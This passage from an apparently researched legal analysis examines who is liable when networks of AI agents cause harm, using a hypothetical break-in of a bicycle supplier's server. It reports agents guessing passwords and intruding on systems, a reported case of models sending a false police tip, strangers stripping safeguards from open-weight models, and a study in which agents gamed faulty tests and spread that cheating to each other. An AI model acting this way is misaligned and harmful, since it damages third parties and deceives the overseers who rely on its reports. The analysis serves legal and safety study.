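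All this would help the teacher, but not the bicycle supplier. The directive compensates only human beings, and it excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Purely financial losses don't trigger liability either. A company that loses $900,000 when agents disable its ordering system therefore has no claim under the directive.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped companies as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. A European supplier therefore has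 to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law, without these presumptions.

The new product rules will not start everywhere on time either, because each member state must first write them into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August 2026, that 12 more countries had drafts, and that Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Digitalhandwerk's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German law was published on 27 October and that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. At least four of the 27 states were therefore ready in the week before the deadline. In a country that is late, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

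National laws will also differ. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will want to use that defence, since even they often cannot explain what a model does. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft omits it. Germany and several other countries keep it.

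### England: existing law and its limits

The United Kingdom has no equivalent rule for software. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only inside a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review that limit. Until it changes, someone in Birmingham whose photographs an agent destroys will usually have to prove negligence, which someone in Hamburg will not have to do if the agent is newly marketed.

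A group of lawyers thinks English law can still deal with harm caused by AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Six barristers drafted the statement, and Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* limits it to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind judges, but they may well follow it because few AI cases have reached them.

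The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that more autonomy makes a developer more likely to be liable.

That may overstate the legal risk for the provider of a general model. The taskforce refers to a developer "and/or" a deployer, which leaves open who would be liable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce also thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. The developer of a narrow application is more exposed to liability. The taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems without developing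 the law further. In the bicycle case, an English court would probably look at the owners of the hired agents before the model provider.

When someone deliberately misuses a model, the taskforce would hold the developer liable only if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. It compares a general model to a knife, whose maker knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because one misused model could do far more damage than one knife. English judges have been willing to consider wider duties. In 2021 the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a company involved in selling a ship for scrap, because it allegedly knew that workers in Bangladesh would probably break the ship up in dangerous conditions. A developer that hands over a model knowing how its users will run it might face a similar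 claim, though the taskforce expects such cases to be rare.

The taskforce also says an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. This seems to punish responsible behavior. A&O Shearman replies that a developer that stops updating faces a worse risk, because more people will suffer harm and a court may call the missing update careless. That argument is convincing for a company with paying customers, but less so for someone who has released a free model and can walk away.

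Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in English law, because the system is not a legal person (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, setting out the statement's position). The bicycle supplier would therefore have to prove that some person or company was careless.

### Washington: lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration would also rather rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefers liability law to new rules. In October, just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

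Lawsuits have some advantages over detailed rules. A jury can look at what a company knew and did in a particular case, and Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But Bessent's sentence describes the law he would like more than current law. If Calo is right that American courts will probably not impose strict liability, creators will be liable for what they build only when somebody proves they were careless. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

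Members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack, Stanciuc reports. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make even careful developers liable for the harm. Neither is law, and bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

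Either approach would help the bicycle supplier somewhat. Under the Hawley–Murphy approach, the supplier could focus its claim on the model's ability to break into computers, but the provider could cite its tests and safeguards in its defence. Those precautions would be no defence under Trahan's approach. The outcome would depend largely on who counts as the developer when a stranger has changed the model.

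### A hosted model, an open-weight model and an altered copy

In the case described so far, both hired agents ran an open-weight model on volunteers' computers. The supplier's chances would change if the provider had hosted the model itself or if the agents had used a copy that someone else had altered.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the provider see the job? | Yes, on its own computers | No | No |
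| Could it correct the model? | Yes, for everyone at once | Only by publishing a new version | Not in copies that others keep |
| Best evidence of carelessness | Earlier incidents it did nothing about | Poor testing before release | Safeguards that were unusually easy to remove |
| Best defence | Reasonable checks on users | Careless instructions from the agents' owners | Somebody else made it dangerous |

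The provider of a hosted model has the most conduct to justify. If three other customers' agents had broken into servers that month, and the provider had neither corrected the model nor looked for similar behavior, a jury could well find it negligent. The provider might say that its customers do not want anyone reading their requests, which is a fair objection to review by employees but a weaker one to an automatic check that stops an agent from attacking a server. The provider's terms of service would not help much against the supplier, who never agreed to them.

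A provider's liability for an open-weight model depends almost entirely on what it did before release, though its later conduct matters a little. If the provider had published a corrected version six months before the harm, with a clear warning about the old one, the owners of the hired agents would have to explain why they were still using the old one.

For an individual victim in Europe, liability would also depend on how the provider released the model. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". A university that posts a model for other researchers is probably exempt. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services may not be, because the directive treats free products as commercial if the supplier has a business purpose. The preamble also requires source code that people can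 freely use, change and pass on, and many open-weight licenses restrict what users may do. The EU's AI Act has its own exemption for open models, which specifically requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use (Interoperable Europe quotes both texts), so a provider may qualify under one law but not the other.

Some victims still have a claim despite the exemption, because a company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. In the bicycle case, the liable parties would be the freelancer and the foreign software company, who offered their agents for money, but neither would be able to pay.

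Suppose a stranger had taken the model, undone its training against breaking into computers and posted the result under a new name. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is treated as a manufacturer. The original provider could argue that the defect did not exist when it released the model. But a stranger who posted the altered copy as a hobby would probably be exempt, and might be impossible to find.

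The definition of a substantial modification could also work against careful providers. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A careful provider will write in that assessment that people may remove the safeguards. A victim could then argue that removing them was not a substantial modification, and that the original provider is still the manufacturer. Courts should be wary of this argument, because it would reward providers for leaving obvious risks out of their assessments.

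American courts have dealt with the same problem in machines. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-molding machine after a factory cut a hole in its safety gate and a worker was hurt. The court said the maker did not have to design a machine that nobody could alter. In 1998 the same court considered the case of a 17-year-old grocery store employee who lost his hand in a meat grinder after the store had removed the safety guard. The court said a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people about using the machine without its guard, even if the alteration defeated a claim that the design was defective.

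Applied to the altered model, these cases mostly favor the provider. A warning might have persuaded the freelancer to choose the original, but would have had no effect on a stranger who removed the safeguards on purpose. English law would probably reach the same result. In the taskforce's view, an independent bad actor's misuse breaks the chain of causation, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

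### Should releasing the weights reduce liability?

One argument for lighter liability is that the provider can no longer monitor or correct the model. Reed and colleagues note that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, and that making one party fully liable would hold it responsible for things it neither knew about nor controlled. Open models also have benefits, since researchers can study them, small firms can adapt them, and people can run them without sending private documents to anyone. The EU said it exempted noncommercial open-source software to protect research and innovation. If one break-in in Ohio could cost the provider of a free model $900,000, fewer developers would release free models, and more users would depend on a few large companies.

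The opposing argument is that a provider has more reason to be careful before release because it cannot correct the model afterward. Release may also be the last point at which anyone can reduce the harm cheaply. A month of extra testing might cost the provider $2 million and improve every copy. If 50,000 deployers each tested the model themselves for $1,000, the total cost would be $50 million, and most of them wouldn't do it. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though hosts and deployers may deserve a share.

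Safeguards in an open-weight model can prevent many accidents even if they stop few determined attackers. Developers of open models argue that anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards, so a month spent adding them may be wasted. That is largely true of criminals, but most people who use software leave the default settings alone. The freelancer in the bicycle case used the model as it came because changing it would have been extra work.

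Negligence law can take account of that difference. A provider that released an open-weight model without checking how it behaves as an agent should be liable when an ordinary user's agent breaks into a server, but it should not normally be liable for harm a stranger caused by retraining the model. Strict liability would be much harsher on the provider of an open-weight model than on a company that hosts one. The host can add a fraction of a cent to each request to pay for insurance, while the provider of a free model earns nothing from the copy that did the damage and may not know it exists.

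## Proving who caused the harm and dividing the loss

A careless model provider owes the supplier nothing unless its carelessness helped cause the break-in. If several parties helped cause it, a court must also decide how much of the $900,000 each pays. Even if the supplier fully proves causation, it can end up collecting little more than a third of its loss.

### When taking one agent away changes nothing

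An act is a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the freelancer's agent guessed a password and the supplier's ordering system would otherwise have kept running, the guess is a but-for cause of the damage.

The test fails when either of two acts would have caused the harm alone. Suppose both hired agents told the server to delete the order database, one second apart. Each owner can truthfully say that the database would have been lost anyway, so on a literal reading of the test neither agent caused the loss. In 1920 Minnesota's highest court rejected that reasoning in a case about a railroad whose fire had merged with another before reaching the plaintiff's land. It held that the railroad could be liable even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone.

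Agents that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. Suppose the supplier's server can handle 800 requests a second, and ten agents checking stock each send 100 a second. The server crashes, but it would also have crashed under 900, so no single agent was necessary to crash it. The current Restatement of Torts counts all ten as causes, because each belonged to a group of acts that was enough to crash the server. That seems right, but an owner whose agent sent a hundred ordinary requests may not have been careless, and an owner who was not careless is normally not liable.

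The but-for test can also implicate too many people. The break-in would not have happened without the protocol, the model, the graphics cards or the firm's request. Courts rely on fault to narrow the list of people who may be liable.

### An address is not a person

Causation was seldom difficult to prove in file-sharing cases, because copying a film was itself the harm. Copyright owners had more trouble finding out who had copied it.

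The owner of *The Cobbler*, an Adam Sandler film, traced BitTorrent sharing of the film to an internet address registered to Thomas Gonzales. According to the law firm DWW, residents and visitors of an adult care home could use the connection. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Gonzales in August 2018. According to Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the court reasoned that being the registered subscriber does not by itself suggest that someone is the infringer, because several people and devices can share an address. The court also found Gonzales not liable for contributory infringement, because he had merely failed to police his connection and had not encouraged anyone to infringe. Bloomberg Law's *Adam Sandler Movie Entity Owes Legal Fees for Copyright Claim* (2018) reports that the film company had to pay $17,000 towards his legal fees.

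The bicycle supplier starts in a worse position than the film company, which needed only a name. The supplier needs several names and also has to find out what each agent did. Its server log shows the address of the computer that ran a hired agent's software, but that may be a rented machine that dozens of other agents also used. The agent's account may lead only to a cryptocurrency wallet.

### How well software finds the faulty agent

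Engineers face a similar problem whenever a team of agents fails at a task, and they have started giving the investigation to AI models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used test of how well models do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems, all but one of them generated by a program. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and marking the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

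The researchers then asked AI models, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job. The models read each log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step with the error was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of about 90 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

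Later methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn each log into a map of which steps relied on which earlier ones, then trace the failure backwards. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines individual handoffs to separate agents that introduced an error from agents that passed it on. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A court would want to make the same distinction, because the owner of an agent that accurately repeated what it received is harder to blame.

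The table compares results on Who&When when the model doing the investigation did not know the correct answer to the original task.

| | Best in the 2025 study | Best in the two 2026 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Generated systems, right agent | 51.1% | 71.2% |
| Generated systems, right step | 16.6% | 55.2% |
| Hand-built system, right agent | 53.4% | 72.4% |
| Hand-built system, right step | 8.8% | 31.0% |

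Bakish and colleagues' method produced both 2026 figures for generated systems, and Guo and colleagues' method produced the 31.0%. The 72.4% came from another method, CHIEF. Small models trained for this job may do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results at finding the step than the strongest methods it tested. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% for the agent and 63.3% for the step, but on a different set of failures.

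In a civil case the supplier must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. CHIEF's output is weaker evidence of this than its 72.4% accuracy suggests, because that figure fell to 51.7% when Bakish and colleagues ran its published code with a different model. A defendant's lawyer would ask about the drop.

Scores also depend on where the failures came from. Who&When Pro, a larger test described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by planting an error in a successful run. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 80.9% of the planted failures they tested from Magentic-One, the hand-built system, but in only 31.0% of its natural ones. Planting an error can leave a trace that real errors don't. In one system that Xu and Gao studied in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), agents recorded no reasoning after the planted error, so picking the last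 step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

Identifying the agents at fault is even harder when there are several. In Xu and Gao's tests, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations. On a more lenient measure it scored 50.0%, barely above the 49.2% scored by blaming every agent in every conversation.

Researchers also disagree about which error to blame. Zhang and colleagues looked for the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, assuming that every later step was then done properly. This is close to the but-for test, except that a court asks what the others would actually have done. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later checker that was supposed to catch the error but missed it. Suppose the bicycle firm's agent had told a hired agent to get the figures by any means, and the hired agent's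 built-in safety check had failed to stop it. Under the first approach, the firm's agent would be to blame, and under the second, the failed check would be. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, and expert witnesses will disagree about this too.

### The missing handoff records

All these tools need logs. Chen and colleagues measured how much less accurate they are when the logs are incomplete, using 220 failures from three systems. With full records, one method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the messages each agent had received and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

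In these experiments, the researchers ran every agent themselves, but in a decentralized network each owner holds only part of the record, if anyone kept one. Srinivasan writes that exchanges between agents are usually not logged and are hard to reconstruct. The law can hold several wrongdoers responsible for the same harm, but she points out that this does not help a victim who cannot show what passed between the agents. The court then also has no evidence for dividing the fault. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this a "problem of many hands".

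One missing message could decide the bicycle case. Suppose the freelancer's agent sent a password to the foreign company's agent, which used it to enter the server. The foreign company has a good defence if the freelancer's agent wrote that the supplier had provided the password, but a much weaker one if it wrote that the password was a guess that had worked. The foreign company kept no log, and the freelancer's log shows only that their agent sent a message of 212 characters.

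Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff. Those records would help the supplier a great deal, but Chen and colleagues' method picked the wrong step about 70% of the time even with full records.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A complete log can still mislead a court if it shows which agent did something but not why. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An agent that could not finish was supposed to stop and explain why.

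Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, as 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

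Some agents would have cheated anyway, so a court would want to know how likely it is that a particular agent cheated because of what it saw. One of Vaid's experiments varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which allows a rough estimate.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat | Share of cheating due to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
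| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

The last column is the increase divided by the higher rate. For GPT-4.1, that is (86 − 9) ÷ 86, or 90%. This calculation assumes that seeing a teammate cheat never stopped an agent from cheating. American courts use similar arithmetic when a plaintiff blames an illness on a chemical. All three results are above 50%, though Luna's is only slightly above, so the teammate's example was more likely than not a cause of the cheating.

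Luna's high starting rate probably came instead from Vaid telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. In a real network, a protocol author who had never met any of the deployers might write that sentence.

These results make it harder to justify putting the whole loss on the deployer whose agent took the last step. A deployer who tested that agent alone would have seen it obey the rule 93% of the time. Another owner's agent could then change how it behaved, even though its model and instructions stayed the same. Suppose the foreign company's agent posted a guessed password to a shared record, the evaluator accepted the entry, and the freelancer's agent then started guessing too. The freelancer would have a good argument for sharing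 the loss with the foreign company and whoever ran the evaluator.

Vaid's results would be a poor argument for a deployer paying nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the choice of model still matters. Now that the results are published, a deployer who tests an agent only on its own also looks less careful. But cheating on a programming test is very different from breaking into a server, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating did not always last either, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

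### When nobody can say which defendant did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in Charles Summers's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it had come from. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he had not fired the shot, a rule lawyers call alternative liability.

This rule would suit a version of the bicycle case in which only one of the two hired agents broke in, both owners were careless, and nobody could tell which agent was responsible. Each owner would have to prove that the other's agent did it. The freelancer would also benefit from keeping a log, which under the ordinary rules mostly helps the supplier. In the original case, both agents took part, so the supplier does not need the rule.

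The rule from the hunters' case would not work against the volunteers. Both hunters had been careless, and each had roughly an even chance of having caused the injury. If 300 volunteers ran the model, the chance that any one of them ran the harmful job is tiny, and most did nothing wrong. Courts also usually expect the victim to sue everyone who might be responsible, which is impossible if one of them is anonymous.

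Market-share liability can deal with larger groups. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, many to the same formula, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

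That works because DES was much the same no matter which company made it. A company with 10% of sales would pay about 10% of all claims, which should roughly match the harm it had done. Agents differ far more. When they could see a cheat that had been accepted, one of Vaid's models never cheated and another nearly always did. If a careful company owned 60% of the agents on a network, it would pay most of the damages for harm caused by another company's reckless agent. Market-share liability would make more sense if four companies sold identical copies of a password-guessing module and nobody could tell whose copy the agents had used.

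### Three ways to share $900,000

Suppose the facts of the break-in are the same except that a single untraceable deployer owned both hired agents, and a court finds five groups at fault. The bicycle firm, as the first deployer, gets 40% of the blame but has only $60,000. The untraceable deployer gets 30%, the model provider 20%, and the node operators and protocol authors 5% each. These shares are invented, and the node operators and protocol authors would have good defences against any liability.

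Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The supplier collects $60,000 from the firm, $180,000 from the provider, and $45,000 each from the node operators and the protocol authors. It recovers $330,000 in total and loses the other $570,000.

Under *joint and several liability*, the supplier may collect the whole loss from any one of them. It would choose the provider, which would pay $900,000 and then ask the others for their shares. The firm can pay $60,000 and the last two groups $45,000 each, so the provider recovers $150,000 and bears the other $750,000, which is 83% of the loss, although it was only 20% at fault.

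Some states compromise by spreading uncollectable shares among the parties who can pay, in proportion to their fault. Here the provider, node operators and protocol authors split the missing $570,000 in the ratio 4:1:1, so the provider owes another $380,000 and the other two groups owe another $95,000 each.

| | Share of fault | Several | Joint and several | Missing shares spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
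| First deployer | 40% ($360,000) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Untraceable deployer | 30% ($270,000) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Model provider | 20% ($180,000) | $180,000 | $750,000 | $560,000 |
| Node operators | 5% ($45,000) | $45,000 | $45,000 | $140,000 |
| Protocol authors | 5% ($45,000) | $45,000 | $45,000 | $140,000 |
| Supplier receives | | $330,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

The figures for node operators are optimistic because $45,000 divided among 300 volunteers is $150 each, and collecting it would probably cost more than that. If their share went uncollected, the provider would owe $795,000 under joint and several liability. If the volunteers paid but the provider went bankrupt, the protocol authors could owe the same amount despite having only 5% of the fault.

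American states differ on which rule applies. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses like the supplier's, but not for pain and suffering. Many other states apply it only to defendants above a certain share of the fault, often 50%. No one reaches 50% here, so in those states the supplier would get $330,000.

Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame whoever is absent from the trial. If the provider persuades the jury to move ten percentage points of fault from itself to the untraceable deployer, who will not be there to object, the supplier loses another $90,000.

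### How each rule changes the care people take

The main economic argument for joint and several liability is that a party who pays for only part of a loss may not bother to prevent it. Suppose the provider could have prevented the break-in, and the $900,000 loss, with $400,000 of extra safety work. The work would have been worth doing, but under several liability it would save the provider only $180,000, so it would be cheaper to skip it and pay. Under joint and several liability it would save $750,000, and the provider would do the work. The two rules differ here only if others were careless too, because a provider that was the only careless party would owe the full $900,000 under either rule.

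Joint and several liability does nothing to make the bicycle firm more careful. The firm could have told its agent to use only public pages, which would have cost almost nothing, but it can lose no more than $60,000 under any of these rules. Joint and several liability puts the pressure on whoever has money, even if somebody poorer could have prevented the harm for less. A company that hosts a model can pass some of that pressure on by requiring its customers to carry insurance, but the provider of an open-weight model cannot. Courts also make mistakes about what was reasonable, so a provider facing a $750,000 bill may spend more on precautions than they are worth.

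Several liability puts more pressure on victims to protect themselves, because a supplier that expects to bear $570,000 of a loss has a strong reason to secure its server. That pressure is useful if a better password would have stopped the agents, but negligence law already reduces a careless victim's damages. It is harder to defend making a careful supplier bear that loss because a network it never joined let in someone untraceable.

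Anonymity is the best argument for joint and several liability in agent networks. Under several liability, the provider pays $180,000 whether or not anybody can find the other deployers. Under joint and several liability, the untraceable deployer costs it an extra $270,000, which gives it a financial reason to keep such people out if it can. The provider of a gateway or hosted model can refuse customers who will not identify themselves, and it seems fair to make a careless provider cover the shares of anonymous customers it accepts. But an open-weight provider cannot refuse anybody. If it owed only its own share, the supplier would be back to $330,000.

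Srinivasan suggests another possibility, which is to presume that the developer of the agent that hired the others is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This would usefully put pressure on someone who can limit which agents the hiring agent may use. If a large software company had built the bicycle firm's agent, the supplier would also have someone who could pay. If the firm's owner had built it himself, the supplier would still have only the same $60,000 to claim against.

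## What the file-sharing lawsuits changed

These rules for sharing a loss prevent harm only if people respond by taking more care. The file-sharing lawsuits are the best evidence of how people respond to liability when nobody runs the whole network. Copyright owners eventually won every major American case against a supplier of file-sharing software. Most of the companies they sued closed or changed their business, but people kept sharing files.

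### From a central index to a published protocol

Shawn Fanning wrote Napster as a teenager and, according to Giblin's *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012), gave no thought to copyright liability when he chose a central index.

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999. By March 2000, two programmers at AOL had released Gnutella, which they wrote in 14 days and which, unlike Napster, needed no central index. AOL was about to merge with Time Warner, a major owner of music and films, and quickly withdrew the program. But thousands of people had already downloaded it, and within days someone released code that did the same job.

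Gnutella worked badly at first because each new user added to everyone else's traffic, and at one point the network was down for more than a month. Kazaa's technology, FastTrack, eased this problem by leaving searches to its supernodes. The law professor Tim Wu wrote that it tried to "strike a balance between suability and scalability". People downloaded Kazaa an estimated 317 million times in less than four years.

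Giblin argues that developers learned from the Napster ruling to avoid liability by staying out of the center of the network and keeping no power to police it. This explains a lot about later designs, but by her dates Gnutella and Kazaa both appeared in 2000, before the appeals court ruled in February 2001, so their developers were probably reacting to the lawsuit itself. Developers of agent protocols may likewise start giving up control as soon as one of them is sued, years before a court decides whether control matters.

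Bram Cohen, who wrote BitTorrent, left the work of listing files and tracking users to other people, and he published the code so that anyone could write a compatible program. He does not seem to have been trying to evade the law. He wrote the program for fans who exchanged large concert recordings with the bands' approval. Giblin reports that, as of 2012, no copyright owner had sued a supplier of BitTorrent software over its users' infringement. Copyright owners instead sued people who ran torrent sites, including Gary Fung.

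The sites then gave up functions too. The Pirate Bay switched off its tracker in November 2009, seven months after a Swedish court convicted the people behind the site, because users' computers could now find each other without the tracker.

BitTorrent disproved Wu's 2003 view that a network designed to avoid liability would have to sacrifice speed or ease of use. It is fast because everyone who downloads a file also helps distribute it. Twitter's engineers used it to cut the time for sending new code to their servers from 40 minutes to 12 seconds.

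### Laws made for people with factories

Giblin's explanation for all this, which she develops in her book *Code Wars*, is that judges had built the law of secondary liability on four assumptions about physical products:

1. Anyone who helps people infringe on a large scale will have some control over them, as the owner of a market hall does over its stallholders.
2. It is expensive to develop and distribute a machine that can make or spread copies.
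3. People who spend that much money want a profit.
4. They keep the design secret from their competitors.

When these assumptions hold, the possible defendants are few and easy to find. A company that makes video recorders has a factory, a bank account and an address, but software can be made without any of these. In 2004 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten published a working file-sharing program in 15 lines of code, and within days somebody had written another in six lines.

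Suing one supplier therefore achieves little once the code is public. If the film studios had sued Cohen's company and won, its program might have disappeared, but dozens of compatible programs would have remained. Giblin argues that the *Grokster* decision led directly to more file-sharing programs, because it drove out businesses that depended on infringement and left hobbyists who had no business to lose. On SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, she counted 2,180 file-sharing projects in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008.

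Those counts don't prove that *Grokster* caused the growth. Both come from after the decision, so they can't show that growth was slower before it, and a project on SourceForge may have almost no users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the lawsuits, reported in its 2008 paper *RIAA v. The People* that an average of 8.9 million people were using file-sharing networks at once in June 2005, the month of the decision, and 9.35 million in 2007. Traffic had doubled in the two years before *Grokster*, so growth seems to have slowed after it, although the company that collected the figures monitored only some networks.

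The best reply to Giblin is that the lawsuits could succeed without eliminating the software. They removed the companies that could advertise, hire engineers and make file sharing look like an ordinary business. They also brought in money, including $30 million from BearShare and $105 million from LimeWire. Kazaa's owners settled in July 2006. In a survey later that year, FastTrack, the network Kazaa used, accounted for 0.06% of file sharing in Germany.

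The reply is right about companies, but the German figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Kazaa's users are unlikely to have all left within a few months, and many had probably already moved to eDonkey or BitTorrent. Giblin is right that the lawsuits did not make the software hard to get. They worked fairly well for record labels that wanted damages, but not for those that wanted people to stop copying their songs.

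### Suing 35,000 people

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade group, began suing people who shared songs. It had sued about 35,000 people when it stopped in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Music industry stops suing song swappers*. Nearly all of them settled, for about $3,500 on average, and the RIAA spent more on legal fees than the campaign brought in.

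Each user's risk of being sued was small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites an estimate that more than 20 million Americans were still using file-sharing programs six months into the campaign. If the RIAA had picked its 35,000 defendants at random from 20 million people, each person would have had about a 1 in 570 chance of being sued over five years. At $3,500 a settlement, the expected cost was about $6, less than the price of an album. People who shared thousands of songs ran a higher risk, and frightening headlines may deter more people than the odds justify.

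The first surveys suggested that the lawsuits had worked very well, but music downloading later partly recovered. *Lesson Spurned?* (Bachmann, 2007) compared three telephone surveys of between 1,358 and 1,555 American internet users. The share who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14.5% at the end of the year, then rose to 22% by early 2005. The share who said they shared files of any kind barely changed during 2003 and reached 24% by 2005, up from 21% at the start. Among those who had stopped downloading music from file-sharing networks, only 26% gave fear of trouble as the main reason, though this figure is based on just 142 answers.

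Some people may have stopped admitting to file sharing in surveys. Measurements of people's computers do show a decline, though for most programs it was much smaller than the surveys implied. Internet News' *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* reports that between November 2002 and November 2003 the number of people running Kazaa fell by 15%, BearShare by 9%, and Grokster by 59%. The surveys also counted legal downloads, so some of the recovery by 2005 may have come from people buying songs.

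Copyright Evidence's *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)* describes another study, which tracked the files shared by 2,056 Kazaa users, chosen from 6,000 of the most active. The tracking ran from March 2003 to March 2004, which covered the RIAA's announcement, its first lawsuits, a court ruling that made it harder to identify users, and a second round of lawsuits. Most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered by more than 90%, and most of the others cut theirs to about a third, according to the extracts in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012). Plenty of music was still available.

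These effects are large, but there are two reasons to discount them. First, people chosen because they are unusually active tend to become less active anyway, and the study had no comparison group free from the threat of a lawsuit. Second, it measured how many files people offered to others, and because the RIAA was suing only uploaders, users could hide their own files and keep downloading.

Later figures show slow growth. Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) quotes the RIAA's preferred estimate that the number of American households downloading music through file sharing rose from 6.9 million to 7.8 million by March 2007. The RIAA called this growth modest, which is fair given how quickly fast internet connections were spreading. The campaign probably held file sharing back for a year or two, but it was hard on the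 people it sued. The RIAA accused one Massachusetts grandmother of downloading rap with Kazaa, which her Macintosh could not run, and later dropped the case.

### Closing Megaupload

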